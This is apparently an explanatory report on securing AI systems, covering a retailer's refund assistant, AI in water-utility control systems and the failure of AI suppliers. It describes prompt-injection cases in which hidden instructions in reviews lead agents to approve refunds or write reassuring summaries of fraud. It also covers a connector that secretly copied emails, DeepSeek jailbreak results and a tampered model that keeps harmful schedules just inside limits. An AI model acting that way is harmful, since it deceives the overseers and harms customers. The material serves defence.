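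Each identity should have only the permissions its task requires, and the receiving system should check them on every call. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permission checks made when it started, so an attacker who compromises one of its components can use account functions that should have required a new check. Narrow permissions cause failures when someone has forgotten a legitimate need, which tempts busy staff to grant every permission.

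An allow-list names the tools, versions and outside addresses an agent may use, and blocks everything else. It limits what an agent can do after a successful injection, but someone has to keep it up to date, and it can't stop misuse of a permitted tool. Postmark-mcp secretly added a blind-copy recipient to ordinary emails, so a list that allowed the connector to send email might not have stopped the copies. A check on the recipients would have been more likely to stop them.

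### Approval and logs

The agencies recommend human approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as deleting important records. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Having a person approve every action soon takes a lot of staff time. If the assistant proposes 300 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes ten hours a day. If only refunds over £50 need approval, and there are 30 of those a day, checking takes one hour.

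An attacker could then ask for many small refunds, so the retailer also needs a daily limit. If the other 270 refunds average £15, they total £4,050 on a normal day. With a daily limit of £6,000 on unapproved refunds, an attacker could take about £1,950 on such a day before the system started sending every refund to a person. All these figures are illustrative.

Approval also fails if people stop paying attention. If one refund in 1,000 is fraudulent, someone who checks 30 a day will see one about once a month. The approval screen should show the customer's own message and the order record, because a model that has followed hidden instructions could write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent request.

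For actions with moderate stakes, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest having several AI agents approve them. This is cheaper than human approval but probably gives less protection than it seems to, because AI models often make the same mistakes. If several agents read the same review containing malicious instructions, they may all follow them.

Logs help the retailer find out what went wrong and which customers it affected. The agencies recommend recording prompts, tool calls, retrieved information and decisions, but warn that the logs can become huge and repetitive. The logs also contain customers' details, which makes them worth stealing. The retailer could keep full conversations for a month and a short record of each tool call for longer. That record would include the customer, the documents the model had read, the model version, the proposed action and the result.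 Agents should not be able to edit any of these logs.

### Defending against prompt injection

Developers can train models to prioritize their owner's instructions, and they can add filters that look for suspicious text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that strong controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also warn that existing security tests for agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use.

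A filter's headline score can therefore be misleading. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks in a vendor's test. If an attacker makes 50 attempts and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A filter that caught 99.9% would reduce this to about 5%. Real attackers can do better than these figures suggest, because they can learn from each failure. Filters also block some honest customers' questions. If the assistant receives 10,000 questions a day, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly block 100 a day.

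Before buying a filter, the retailer should ask whether the testers could adapt their attacks to it, how many attempts they made, and how often the filter blocked normal questions. The retailer should then run a similar test on its own assistant and count the harmful actions that the order system accepted, because an injection that triggers a refund matters much more than one that changes the assistant's tone.

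Separating reading from acting gives more dependable protection. The agencies recommend distinct roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the retailer's case, one agent could read the customer's message and any documents, then choose a reason for the return from a list of six. Ordinary software would pass only that choice to the part that prepares refunds. Hidden instructions could still make the first agent choose the wrong reason, but they couldn't specify another customer's order or a larger amount. The assistant would be less flexible, so a customer with an unusual problem would have to wait for a person.

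### Testing after a model changes

The retailer already asks its hosted model the same questions every day to detect unannounced changes. Once the assistant has tools, these regression tests should check which tool it calls and what details it passes, rather than its wording, which can vary without causing harm. The tests should use a copy of the order system that contains no real customer records.

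Models can respond differently to identical prompts, so the retailer has to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose it runs 400 tests a night and the current model makes a wrong tool call in 2% of them, or eight on average. An alarm set at 15 or more errors would go off by chance about once every two months, if the tests were independent. It would go off on about 90% of nights if a new model's error rate were 5%, but on fewer than a quarter of nights if the rate were 3%, so the retailer should also compare weekly averages.

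Some actions need a stricter rule. If the assistant tries even once to open another customer's order, the retailer should investigate before the shop opens.

If each test cost a penny, 400 tests a night would cost about £1,460 a year. Staff time would probably cost more, because someone has to investigate alarms and update the tests when products or policies change. If the host keeps older versions of the model available, the retailer can go back to the one it tested. Otherwise, the retailer can switch off the refund tool and let the assistant keep answering questions while staff test the new model.

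## Putting AI into critical national infrastructure

AI is harder to add safely to operational technology (OT), meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment, than to office software. A water company's pump controllers are OT, and the company can't stop pumping while it investigates a model, whereas the retailer can switch off the refund tool and keep trading when its assistant goes wrong.

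### How operational technology differs

An attack in October 2026 showed several of OT's weaknesses. Intruders reached the refrigeration controllers of roughly 700 French supermarkets (Kovacs, 2026, *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*) and turned up the temperature, which thawed the food. *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the equipment was old, no longer received updates, and was connected directly to the internet with default passwords.

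A company can restore stolen or encrypted files from a backup, but it can't reverse physical damage such as thawed food or a flooded street. Replacing the equipment is slow too, because utilities buy pumps and controllers to last for decades. Even when a fix exists, installing it may mean stopping the equipment. If a treatment plant stops for maintenance twice a year, a fix that arrives at a random time waits three months on average, compared with the retailer's 24-hour limit for urgent fixes.

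Some OT exists only to prevent accidents. A float switch that stops a pump when a tank is full must work during a power cut, a network failure or a cyberattack, so engineers give it no outside connections. An AI service in a distant data centre can't meet that requirement, however accurate it is.

### From sensors to business systems

Engineers often describe OT with the Purdue Model, which arranges an organisation's systems in levels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses it to show where AI might fit. Australia's Signals Directorate and seven other agencies contributed to this guidance. The water company's equipment fits the levels like this:

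| Level | At the water company | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Tank sensors, pumps, valves | Supplying data for training |
| 1: local controllers | Pump controllers | Small models that spot odd readings or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | The screen for one pumping station | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Control room and its archive of readings | Predicting maintenance; advising operators |
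| 4 and 5: business systems | Billing, planning, email | Improving workflows; comparing office and OT data for signs of an attack |

Predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5. The level also roughly indicates how long people have to correct a mistake. A bad maintenance forecast at level 3 might do no harm for weeks, but a bad command at level 1 can damage a pump in minutes.

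### The four principles

The guidance begins by asking operators to understand AI. Models can drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from their training data. When the water company replaces a large pump, for example, its old records no longer describe the network. Staff can also lose the skill of working without the model. The agencies want operators to learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of a machine. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

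Under the second principle, an operator should assess whether AI suits the job at all, since an established technology might do it with less risk. NSA (2025), one of the agencies, recommends adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance gives a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Setting targets in advance is a good idea because it gives the operator a reason to remove a model that misses them. But the only risk listed in the example is replacing parts too early, and a missed failure would usually be worse.

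This principle also covers data. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and flow readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain patterns from them for much longer. The agencies prefer that OT systems push data to the AI system, so that it never needs standing access to the control network.

Vendors increasingly build AI into OT products, sometimes in ways that need an internet connection. The guidance tells buyers to ask vendors to:

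- explain what AI a product contains and where its models run, and supply an SBOM
- warn customers if they find signs that the AI gives improper advice or takes inappropriate action, even if there is no security flaw
- say whether the product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud
- let the operator switch AI features off
- accept limits on using the operator's data for training.

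The ability to switch AI off is probably the most valuable of these, since it still helps when the vendor's other answers turn out to be wrong. A regional water company may have to choose a different product to get that ability.

The third principle concerns governance. An operator should give named people responsibility for the data, the model and its daily use, and include AI in its existing security audits. Tests should begin on equipment built for testing, where mistakes do little harm, and move to realistic systems with real controllers before anyone tries the model in live service. The water company could connect a spare pump controller to a simulated tank. This would reveal problems that its acceptance tests of the forecasts can't, such as the controller misreading the schedule's format. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, so a certificate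 may be weak evidence of how a system will perform in a control room.

The last principle is to build in oversight and failsafes. Operators should define safe limits, log the AI system's actions under its own identity, and return to ordinary automation or manual control when its performance falls below a threshold. They should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose the water company has 100 pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing next month. Its model catches 90% of coming failures but wrongly flags 5% of healthy pumps. On average, it will flag 0.9 failing pumps and about five healthy ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be real. Staff who have checked several healthy pumps in a row may ignore the next alarm.

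The agencies want people involved in critical decisions but warn that people come to rely too much on automation. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told Powell, in an interview for the computing professional body BCS, that clicking "approve" without understanding isn't a real mitigation. Human approval therefore needs a backstop that works when the human is tired, and fixed limits provide one.

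### Systems that advise, decide or act

Britain's electricity system operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar power, which the non-profit Open Climate Fix helped to develop. Engineers consult the forecasts but decide themselves how much other generation to keep ready. If the forecasts stopped, the engineers could use older methods, but they would probably keep more spare generation running, at extra cost.

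Stroke software from the company Viz.ai, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2018, acts more independently. It examines brain scans for a suspected blockage in a large blood vessel and decides whether to alert a specialist. Doctors still make the diagnosis and review every scan in the usual way. If the software stops, the patient may lose time, but the scan will still be reviewed. This fallback is better than most because doctors are already doing the usual review when the software stops.

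In 2018, Google DeepMind described an AI system that directly controlled the cooling in Google's data centres, choosing new settings every five minutes. A local control system checked each setting against limits the operators had chosen, and the operators could switch from AI control to ordinary rules at any time. The AI saved about 30% of cooling energy on average, so losing it would raise costs but not necessarily stop the cooling.

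The label "advises" can be misleading. United Utilities' sewer sensors advise staff about likely blockages, who can then send someone to look. But if operators accept every recommendation from an advisory system without checking it, the system is making the decisions in practice.

### The water company's design

A water company's tanks should not run empty even if its AI forecaster fails or produces malicious forecasts. The details and figures below are illustrative.

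1. **Readings go out.** Tank levels and pump records leave the control network through a data diode, a device whose hardware can pass data in only one direction.
2. **The model recommends.** It runs in the cloud and sends its schedule to a screen outside the control network.
3. **An operator decides.** If the schedule looks right, the operator types it into the control system.
4. **A fixed check follows.** Software inside the control network rejects any schedule that breaks the four-hour limit, measured at average demand. It assumes the highest demand on record.
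5. **The pump controllers have their own limits.** They start the reserve pumps if a tank falls to four hours' supply, and stop all pumps when it is full, whatever the schedule says.

The diode prevents the control network from receiving confirmation that its data arrived, so the network should number each record to let the receiving system detect gaps.

Typing in the schedule by hand avoids creating an automatic route into the control network. Typing the 24 daily entries takes about five minutes, and the fixed check also catches dangerous typing errors. A company with hundreds of pumps would need an automatic route, which should accept only a short file of times and pump numbers.

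### Three failures

**A wrong forecast.** At 4 pm, a tank holds 9 million litres, and its district uses 1 million litres an hour on average. The model predicts demand of 1.2 million litres an hour until 10 pm and schedules pumps to supply 0.8 million, so the tank should hold 6.6 million litres at 10 pm. The fixed check assumes the record demand of 1.6 million litres an hour, which would leave 4.2 million. The schedule passes because this is just above the minimum of 4 million.

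The evening is the hottest ever, and demand reaches 1.8 million litres an hour, so the tank loses 1 million litres an hour. An alarm sounds at 5:40 pm, when the level is 1 million litres below the plan, and the operator has more than three hours to respond. If nobody does, the tank reaches the limit at 9 pm and the controller starts the reserve pumps. These raise the supply to 2 million litres an hour, and the tank slowly refills. Customers still have water even though the operator, the model and the fixed check have all failed.

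At that evening's demand, 4 million litres would last only a little over two hours, so the limit is less generous than it sounds. The company should also test the reserve pumps regularly, since this design depends on them most when everything else has failed.

Suppose an attacker steals the contractor's update account and uses it to replace the model's weights. When the cloud service next loads the model, it compares the file's hash with the approved one, finds a mismatch and doesn't run the model. If the attacker has also disabled that check, the tampered model can send harmful schedules, but it can't operate a pump.

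A clever attacker would keep the model's schedules within the limits. The model could still waste electricity, or leave each tank just above four hours' supply every evening so that a burst main would do more harm. The company can check for this by comparing the model's average tank levels and electricity costs with those from hand-made schedules.

The design gives much less protection against a malicious update to the pump controllers, because they enforce the final limit. The forecasting contractor should have no access to the controllers or to the fixed check. A float switch that works without software would still prevent an overflow.

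Suppose the link to the cloud fails at 2 pm. The control system already has that day's schedule, so nothing changes until it expires at midnight. Operators then plan by hand. If they don't, the controllers fill the tanks based on how full they are, which is safe but uses more expensive electricity. If the model normally saves £240 a day, a week without it costs about £1,700, so the company can wait until it understands a failure before it reconnects.

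### Keeping manual operation possible

Operators can plan by hand only if they practise. Suppose the company has 12 operators, and each plans one full day by hand every three months. The company would lose the model's savings on 48 days a year, about £11,500 in total. Operators could practise for free by writing schedules that nobody uses, but they would be less likely to discover a missing password or an out-of-date map of the pipes.

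Government advice now goes further and asks operators to prepare for losing every outside connection. CISA announced its CI Fortify initiative on 5 May 2026. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* explains that operators should be able to work without reliable telecoms, internet access or vendors, and to restore compromised systems while isolated. The initiative isn't binding, but operators may find it difficult to ignore after an incident, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

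The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) followed in July with detailed guidance on isolating vital OT and the systems that support it from all other networks. ASD's *CI Fortify* (2026) explains that operators must first record every connection to those networks, because they can't cut a link they don't know about. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises American water utilities to remove any dependence on office IT that would break the isolation, and to keep a paper copy of the plan.

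The water company might find that its control room sets its clocks from a server on the office network. Nobody would notice until a drill cut the link and the clocks drifted apart, which could bring back the timing error that once made the tanks fill an hour late. The company should run the first drill on a mild day with full tanks.

### AI depends on the infrastructure it serves

Data centres need electricity, telecoms and often water for cooling, and the companies that provide these buy cloud and AI services from data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but the share varies widely between countries. In Ireland, it was 22% of metered electricity that year, according to official statistics.

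Protective equipment at data centres can disturb the grid where many of them are close together. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage disturbances in 82 seconds. Some 60 data centres switched to backup power. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid, found that this cut demand by about 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Many backup systems would tolerate one or two disturbances, but after three within a minute they kept the data centres on backup power until staff reconnected the sites to the grid by hand.

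Each data centre responded reasonably to protect its customers' computers, but together their responses left the grid with too much generation. Voltage and frequency rose, and grid operators had to intervene. There was no blackout, but a larger loss of demand could be more dangerous. A utility wouldn't find this common-cause failure by asking its own cloud provider about reliability.

Heat also links cloud failures to water demand. During the British heatwave of July 2022, cooling failures disrupted Google and Oracle cloud services in London, and both data centres of the hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' failed on the same day. Water demand peaks in hot weather too, so the forecaster is most likely to lose its cloud region when the company most wants a forecast. Suppose the region fails on one day in 1,000 overall, but on one in 50 of the ten hottest days each year. If the company ignored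 the link with heat, it would expect a failure on one of those ten days about once a century, when the true rate would be once every five years.

The dependence becomes circular if the water company also supplies the data centre. Low water pressure could interrupt the cooling, which could stop the model that plans the pumping. Operating the pumps manually removes the dependence on the model. Similarly, a power company shouldn't need a cloud service to restart the grid after a blackout if that service can't restart without grid power.

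Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. EU rules on critical services cover data centre providers, and Australia's critical infrastructure law covers data storage and processing. The United States kept its list of 16 critical sectors in 2024 without adding one for data centres, which mostly come under information technology. The classification can help a data centre get government support in an emergency, but it doesn't add physical backups such as a second power line.

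### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The NCSC, which published its latest annual review on 3 November 2026, considers a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In British intelligence assessments, that phrase normally means a probability of about 80% to 90%. The NCSC also regards China as the state best placed to use AI against this infrastructure. China has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

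The forecast is less specific than it sounds. Ransomware that locked a utility's billing system would presumably count, even if it didn't interrupt the water supply. And as criminals use AI for more of their programming, more attacks will qualify as "AI-powered".

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long and attackers can now find on a huge scale. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88% of incidents in large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

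Infrastructure is already a frequent target of cyber-attacks. The NCSC handled about 200 incidents affecting CNI between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026). ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* adds that this total includes incidents affecting organisations that support CNI, and that some intruders are establishing footholds to use in a future conflict. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded.

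These assessments mostly concern attackers who use AI as a tool. There is much less evidence about attacks on the AI components inside infrastructure. In 2025, the NCSC judged that the growing use of AI in CNI almost certainly gives adversaries more to attack. But the official Powell interviewed said that most recent "AI supply chain attacks" had been traditional software compromises. The thefts of LiteLLM's credentials fit that description.

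No public case appears to show a compromised AI component causing an infrastructure failure. The French refrigeration attack is not an example, since Horne said it wasn't an AI attack. One reason may be that few operators let AI control equipment. An operator might also record a tampered model's bad schedule as an ordinary forecasting error and never examine the weights.

A water company with a limited budget should replace default passwords and take old controllers off the internet before paying to search its forecasting model for backdoors. Isolating the controllers also protects them from a poisoned model.

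## Preparing for a supplier's failure or compromise

A water company that can plan its pumping by hand can cope without its forecasting model. The retailer has no such reserve unless it prepares a fallback, a tested way to continue the service without the component that has failed. The right fallback depends on why a supplier has become unusable. Four kinds of event need different responses:

| Event | Usual warning | Can the customer go on using the component? | First response |
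|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Yes, once it comes back | Switch to the fallback and wait |
| Withdrawn or changed service | Days to months | Until the deadline | Test a replacement |
| Political or legal cut-off | Hours to months | No, even though it works | Find a supplier that the same decision doesn't cover |
| Discovered compromise | None, and the harm may have begun months earlier | No, even if it seems to work | Stop using it and find out what it reached |

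### Outages, including a permanent one

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage of about 14 and a half hours in its northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of a program that updated the network addresses of a database service. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left the service with no addresses.

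AWS restored the addresses in under three hours. By then, the system that starts new servers had too large a backlog to recover by itself, and AWS had no established procedure for fixing it. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

During the AWS outage, servers that were already running kept working, so a company with spare servers switched on was much better off than one that planned to start them in an emergency. For about an hour and a half, many customers couldn't sign in to AWS's control panel, including some who were trying to reach other regions. They couldn't open a support case for almost three hours. Customers with live copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, although updates between regions were slow.

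On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network delivers about 20% of the world's websites, failed for about five and a half hours. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists Shopify among the other services affected. Cloudflare's chief executive blamed a change to database permissions that doubled the size of an important file (Krebs on Security, 2025). A Shopify store that used OpenAI as its main AI supplier and Anthropic as its backup might have had trouble with both suppliers and with its checkout.

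Another simultaneous failure, on 3 September 2026, has no confirmed common cause. Claude had problems for almost three hours, and Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's began 80 minutes after Claude's. The two overlapped for at least 34 minutes, and perhaps for 93 if one counts a second period of errors at ChatGPT. Grok failed around the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to "impacted compute partners", without naming them. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) points out that such services often fail, but rarely all at once.

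In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS first expected recovery to take at least a day, but by the end of April it expected several months. On 15 September, it told customers that it couldn't restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS is replacing the equipment but has given no date for restoring its services.

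A zone is a group of data centres with its own power supply, and cloud providers encourage customers to spread their systems across several zones in a region. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said this wasn't enough in Bahrain because the damage spanned multiple zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

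MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) shows how customers' options narrowed during an outage in Bahrain. MongoDB runs databases for other companies on AWS. On 2 March, only one Bahrain zone had a power problem, and MongoDB listed waiting for repairs as one of its customers' options. By 1 April, its Bahrain databases had stopped working, and nobody could move them or restore their backups. Customers seem to have had about three weeks to copy their data out, but they couldn't have known when that time would end. On 3 September, MongoDB marked the incident "resolved" to make its status page easier to use, while explaining that the problem was continuing. Any customer who relied on software to read that label would have wrongly recorded a recovery.

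*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes widespread regional and global disruption, but Fortune (2026) called the early disruption localised and limited. How badly customers were affected depended greatly on their preparation. MongoDB expected customers with copies of their data in unaffected regions to notice little or nothing, and AWS says most customers have since resumed work elsewhere.

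### A supplier that withdraws its service

Model suppliers often retire old versions. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API. A retailer using the model could test a replacement in that time.

Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, had far less time. In June 2025, its chief executive said Anthropic had given it under five days' notice before cutting nearly all its direct access to several Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to look for capacity from other companies that host Claude, and regained direct access about six weeks later, after a different company agreed to buy it. Because Windsurf had done nothing wrong as a customer, its case shows that paying on time and following the rules is not enough protection.

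### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic lost a government customer after refusing to drop contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the US defence secretary ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the formal notice of 4 March took effect immediately. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. On 6 March, it ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days, by 2 September.

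Two courts have reached different conclusions, under different laws, about US government designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work.

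The main technical disagreement matters to anyone who uses a hosted model. Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't stay on an old version for ever. Both claims can be true, because a supplier may be unable to switch off a model in use but still decide what the next one will refuse to do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also describes the dissent, in which Judge Henderson argued that the law covers deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

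The appeal ruling still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues from three earlier cases that a rehearing is likely. A defence contractor can't base its plans on a guess about the result. Buying Claude through a different cloud provider wouldn't help either, because the ban applies to the model regardless of who supplies it.

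### A chat product that exposed its customers

In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product made by Salesloft, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers dated the thefts to 8–18 August and counted more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

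An investigation later found that the attacker had entered Salesloft's GitHub account in March, so Drift's customers had to consider months of possible exposure. LiteLLM's customers could date their exposure precisely because the malicious releases were available for only hours.

### A small number of suppliers

These events spread widely partly because so few companies supply cloud computing and AI models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of businesses' spending on language models. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and so has an interest in the ranking, but the overall concentration is hard to doubt.

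The suppliers also depend on one another. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and rent computing to it, and OpenAI rents computing from several cloud companies, including Amazon. The retailer could therefore buy models from two firms that both run in one company's data centres.

Several cloud providers sell the same Claude models, so a customer can arrange access through a second provider and switch to it with almost no loss of quality if the first has an outage. A second provider would not help if the model itself were withdrawn, banned or compromised.

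### Four fallbacks for the retailer

The retailer has four main choices. All numbers are illustrative, and "usefulness" means the share of the assistant's normal value that the fallback preserves.

| Fallback | Yearly cost | Switching time | Usefulness | What it shares with the main service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted model | £6,000 | Seconds | 95% | The gateway, and perhaps a cloud or network company |
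| Open-weight model on the retailer's own server | £20,000 | 10 minutes | 75% | The product catalogue and order system |
| Simple program that searches written answers and tracks orders | £1,500 | Seconds | 40% | The website, catalogue and order system |
| Staff | £2,000 | 15 minutes, longer at night | 10% | The order system and phones |

If a retailer's AI assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, staff can't replace it, because at four minutes each the questions would take 667 hours a day. The retailer could have staff answer only the 500 most urgent, which would take about 33.

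A second hosted model needs regular use. If the gateway always sends it 2% of questions, the retailer will soon notice an expired key or a changed model. The retailer should also ask how much traffic the second supplier will accept during a large outage, when many other customers will be switching too. The head of one AWS partner told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for running models is.

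To compare the choices, suppose each hour without the assistant costs the retailer £300 in lost sales and extra phone calls. It expects to lose 92 hours in an average year:

| Cause | Expected hours a year |
|---|---|
| Short outages at the main model supplier | 30 |
| Failure of something both model suppliers use | 4 |
| Faults in the gateway | 10 |
| Compromise of the gateway, which stays off for five days (10% chance) | 12 |
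| Loss of the main supplier for 30 days (5% chance) | 36 |

The second hosted model helps only with the first and last causes. It covers 66 hours at 95% usefulness, which is worth 66 × 0.95 × £300, or about £18,800. The other three fallbacks can bypass the gateway, so they cover all 92 hours.

| Choice | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted model | £18,800 | £6,000 | £12,800 |
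| Own server | £20,700 | £20,000 | £700 |
| Simple program | £11,000 | £1,500 | £9,500 |
| Staff | £2,800 | £2,000 | £800 |
| Second hosted model and simple program | £21,900 | £7,500 | £14,400 |

The retailer should choose the combination in the last row. The simple program is much worse than either model, but it works during the 26 hours when the second supplier can't help. Adding the server to this pair would bring in only another £2,700 a year. The server would pay for itself only if an hour without the assistant cost at least about £2,200.

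The 5% chance of losing the main supplier is a guess, and one political decision could remove both hosted models. Even if every 30-day loss removed both, the server would be worth only about £6,500 a year. A cheaper precaution is to keep a copy of an open-weight model with tested installation instructions, and rent a machine from another cloud provider if both hosted models disappear. This might cost £1,000 a year and take a day to start. In the same pessimistic case, it would be worth about £3,300 a year after rental costs.

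### Which open-weight model to keep

Once the retailer has a copy of an open-weight model, the model's maker can't withdraw or change that copy. The best open-weight models come from China. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in December 2026 that they were about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight models are further behind.

Tests give some support to security concerns about Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. Agents running on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their task. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training), the same DeepSeek model complied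 with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but that this rose to 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike had no evidence that anyone had intended this, and suggested it might be an unplanned side effect of the model's political training.

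CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and CrowdStrike sells security products. These interests aren't a reason to dismiss their measurements, which show weak defences and odd behaviour in DeepSeek models that are now more than a year old. But neither organisation showed that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor, and their results provide little evidence about newer models from other Chinese companies, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi series.

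Defenders of Chinese open-weight models can also point out that a model on the retailer's own server doesn't send customers' questions to China if the retailer blocks the server's outside connections. Outsiders can test the weights and change them. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the original censored. Most Western developers don't publish their training data either, so the inventory would usually list it as "unknown" for a Western model too.

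Chinese models pose a risk even if nobody finds a backdoor in them. Chinese law can oblige companies to help the state's intelligence services, and current tests can't rule out a backdoor that only a rare trigger would activate. A government might also ban the models. In 2020 Britain told its telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. An infrastructure operator that chose a Chinese model in case it lost access to American ones could end up losing access to both.

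For the retailer's assistant, being a few more months behind hardly matters, because answering questions about returns doesn't require the newest model. The retailer can choose an American model, or a smaller one with better records, such as Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025 with documentation of its training data and methods. Size also limits the choice. The 2025 model Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the retailer would need at least seven accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

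A company that needs the strongest model for difficult work may reasonably decide differently. It should then not give the Chinese model access keys or let it act without a check outside the model. The same rule is sensible for the American model.

### Domestic capacity or many allied suppliers

Some governments want to build AI capacity at home, while others would rather buy from many suppliers in friendly countries.

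The best argument for domestic capacity is that a foreign supplier must obey its own government. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows how quickly a government can act against a supplier, though in that case both were American. Domestic data centres can keep essential services running when a country has lost its foreign connections, and a government can make domestic developers open their records to inspectors.

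This policy is expensive. In February 2025, the EU announced a €20 billion fund for four very large AI computing centres. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure. A smaller country would probably get weaker models for its money and would still import the chips. Its government might also feel obliged to use a poor domestic product because public money had paid for it.

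Supporters of using allied suppliers can point to the Gulf, where customers who kept all their data in Bahrain lost it, while those with copies abroad could recover. A week before Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let the government store data on foreign cloud services, and it then moved large amounts out of the country. Competition between suppliers also gives customers better models at lower prices.

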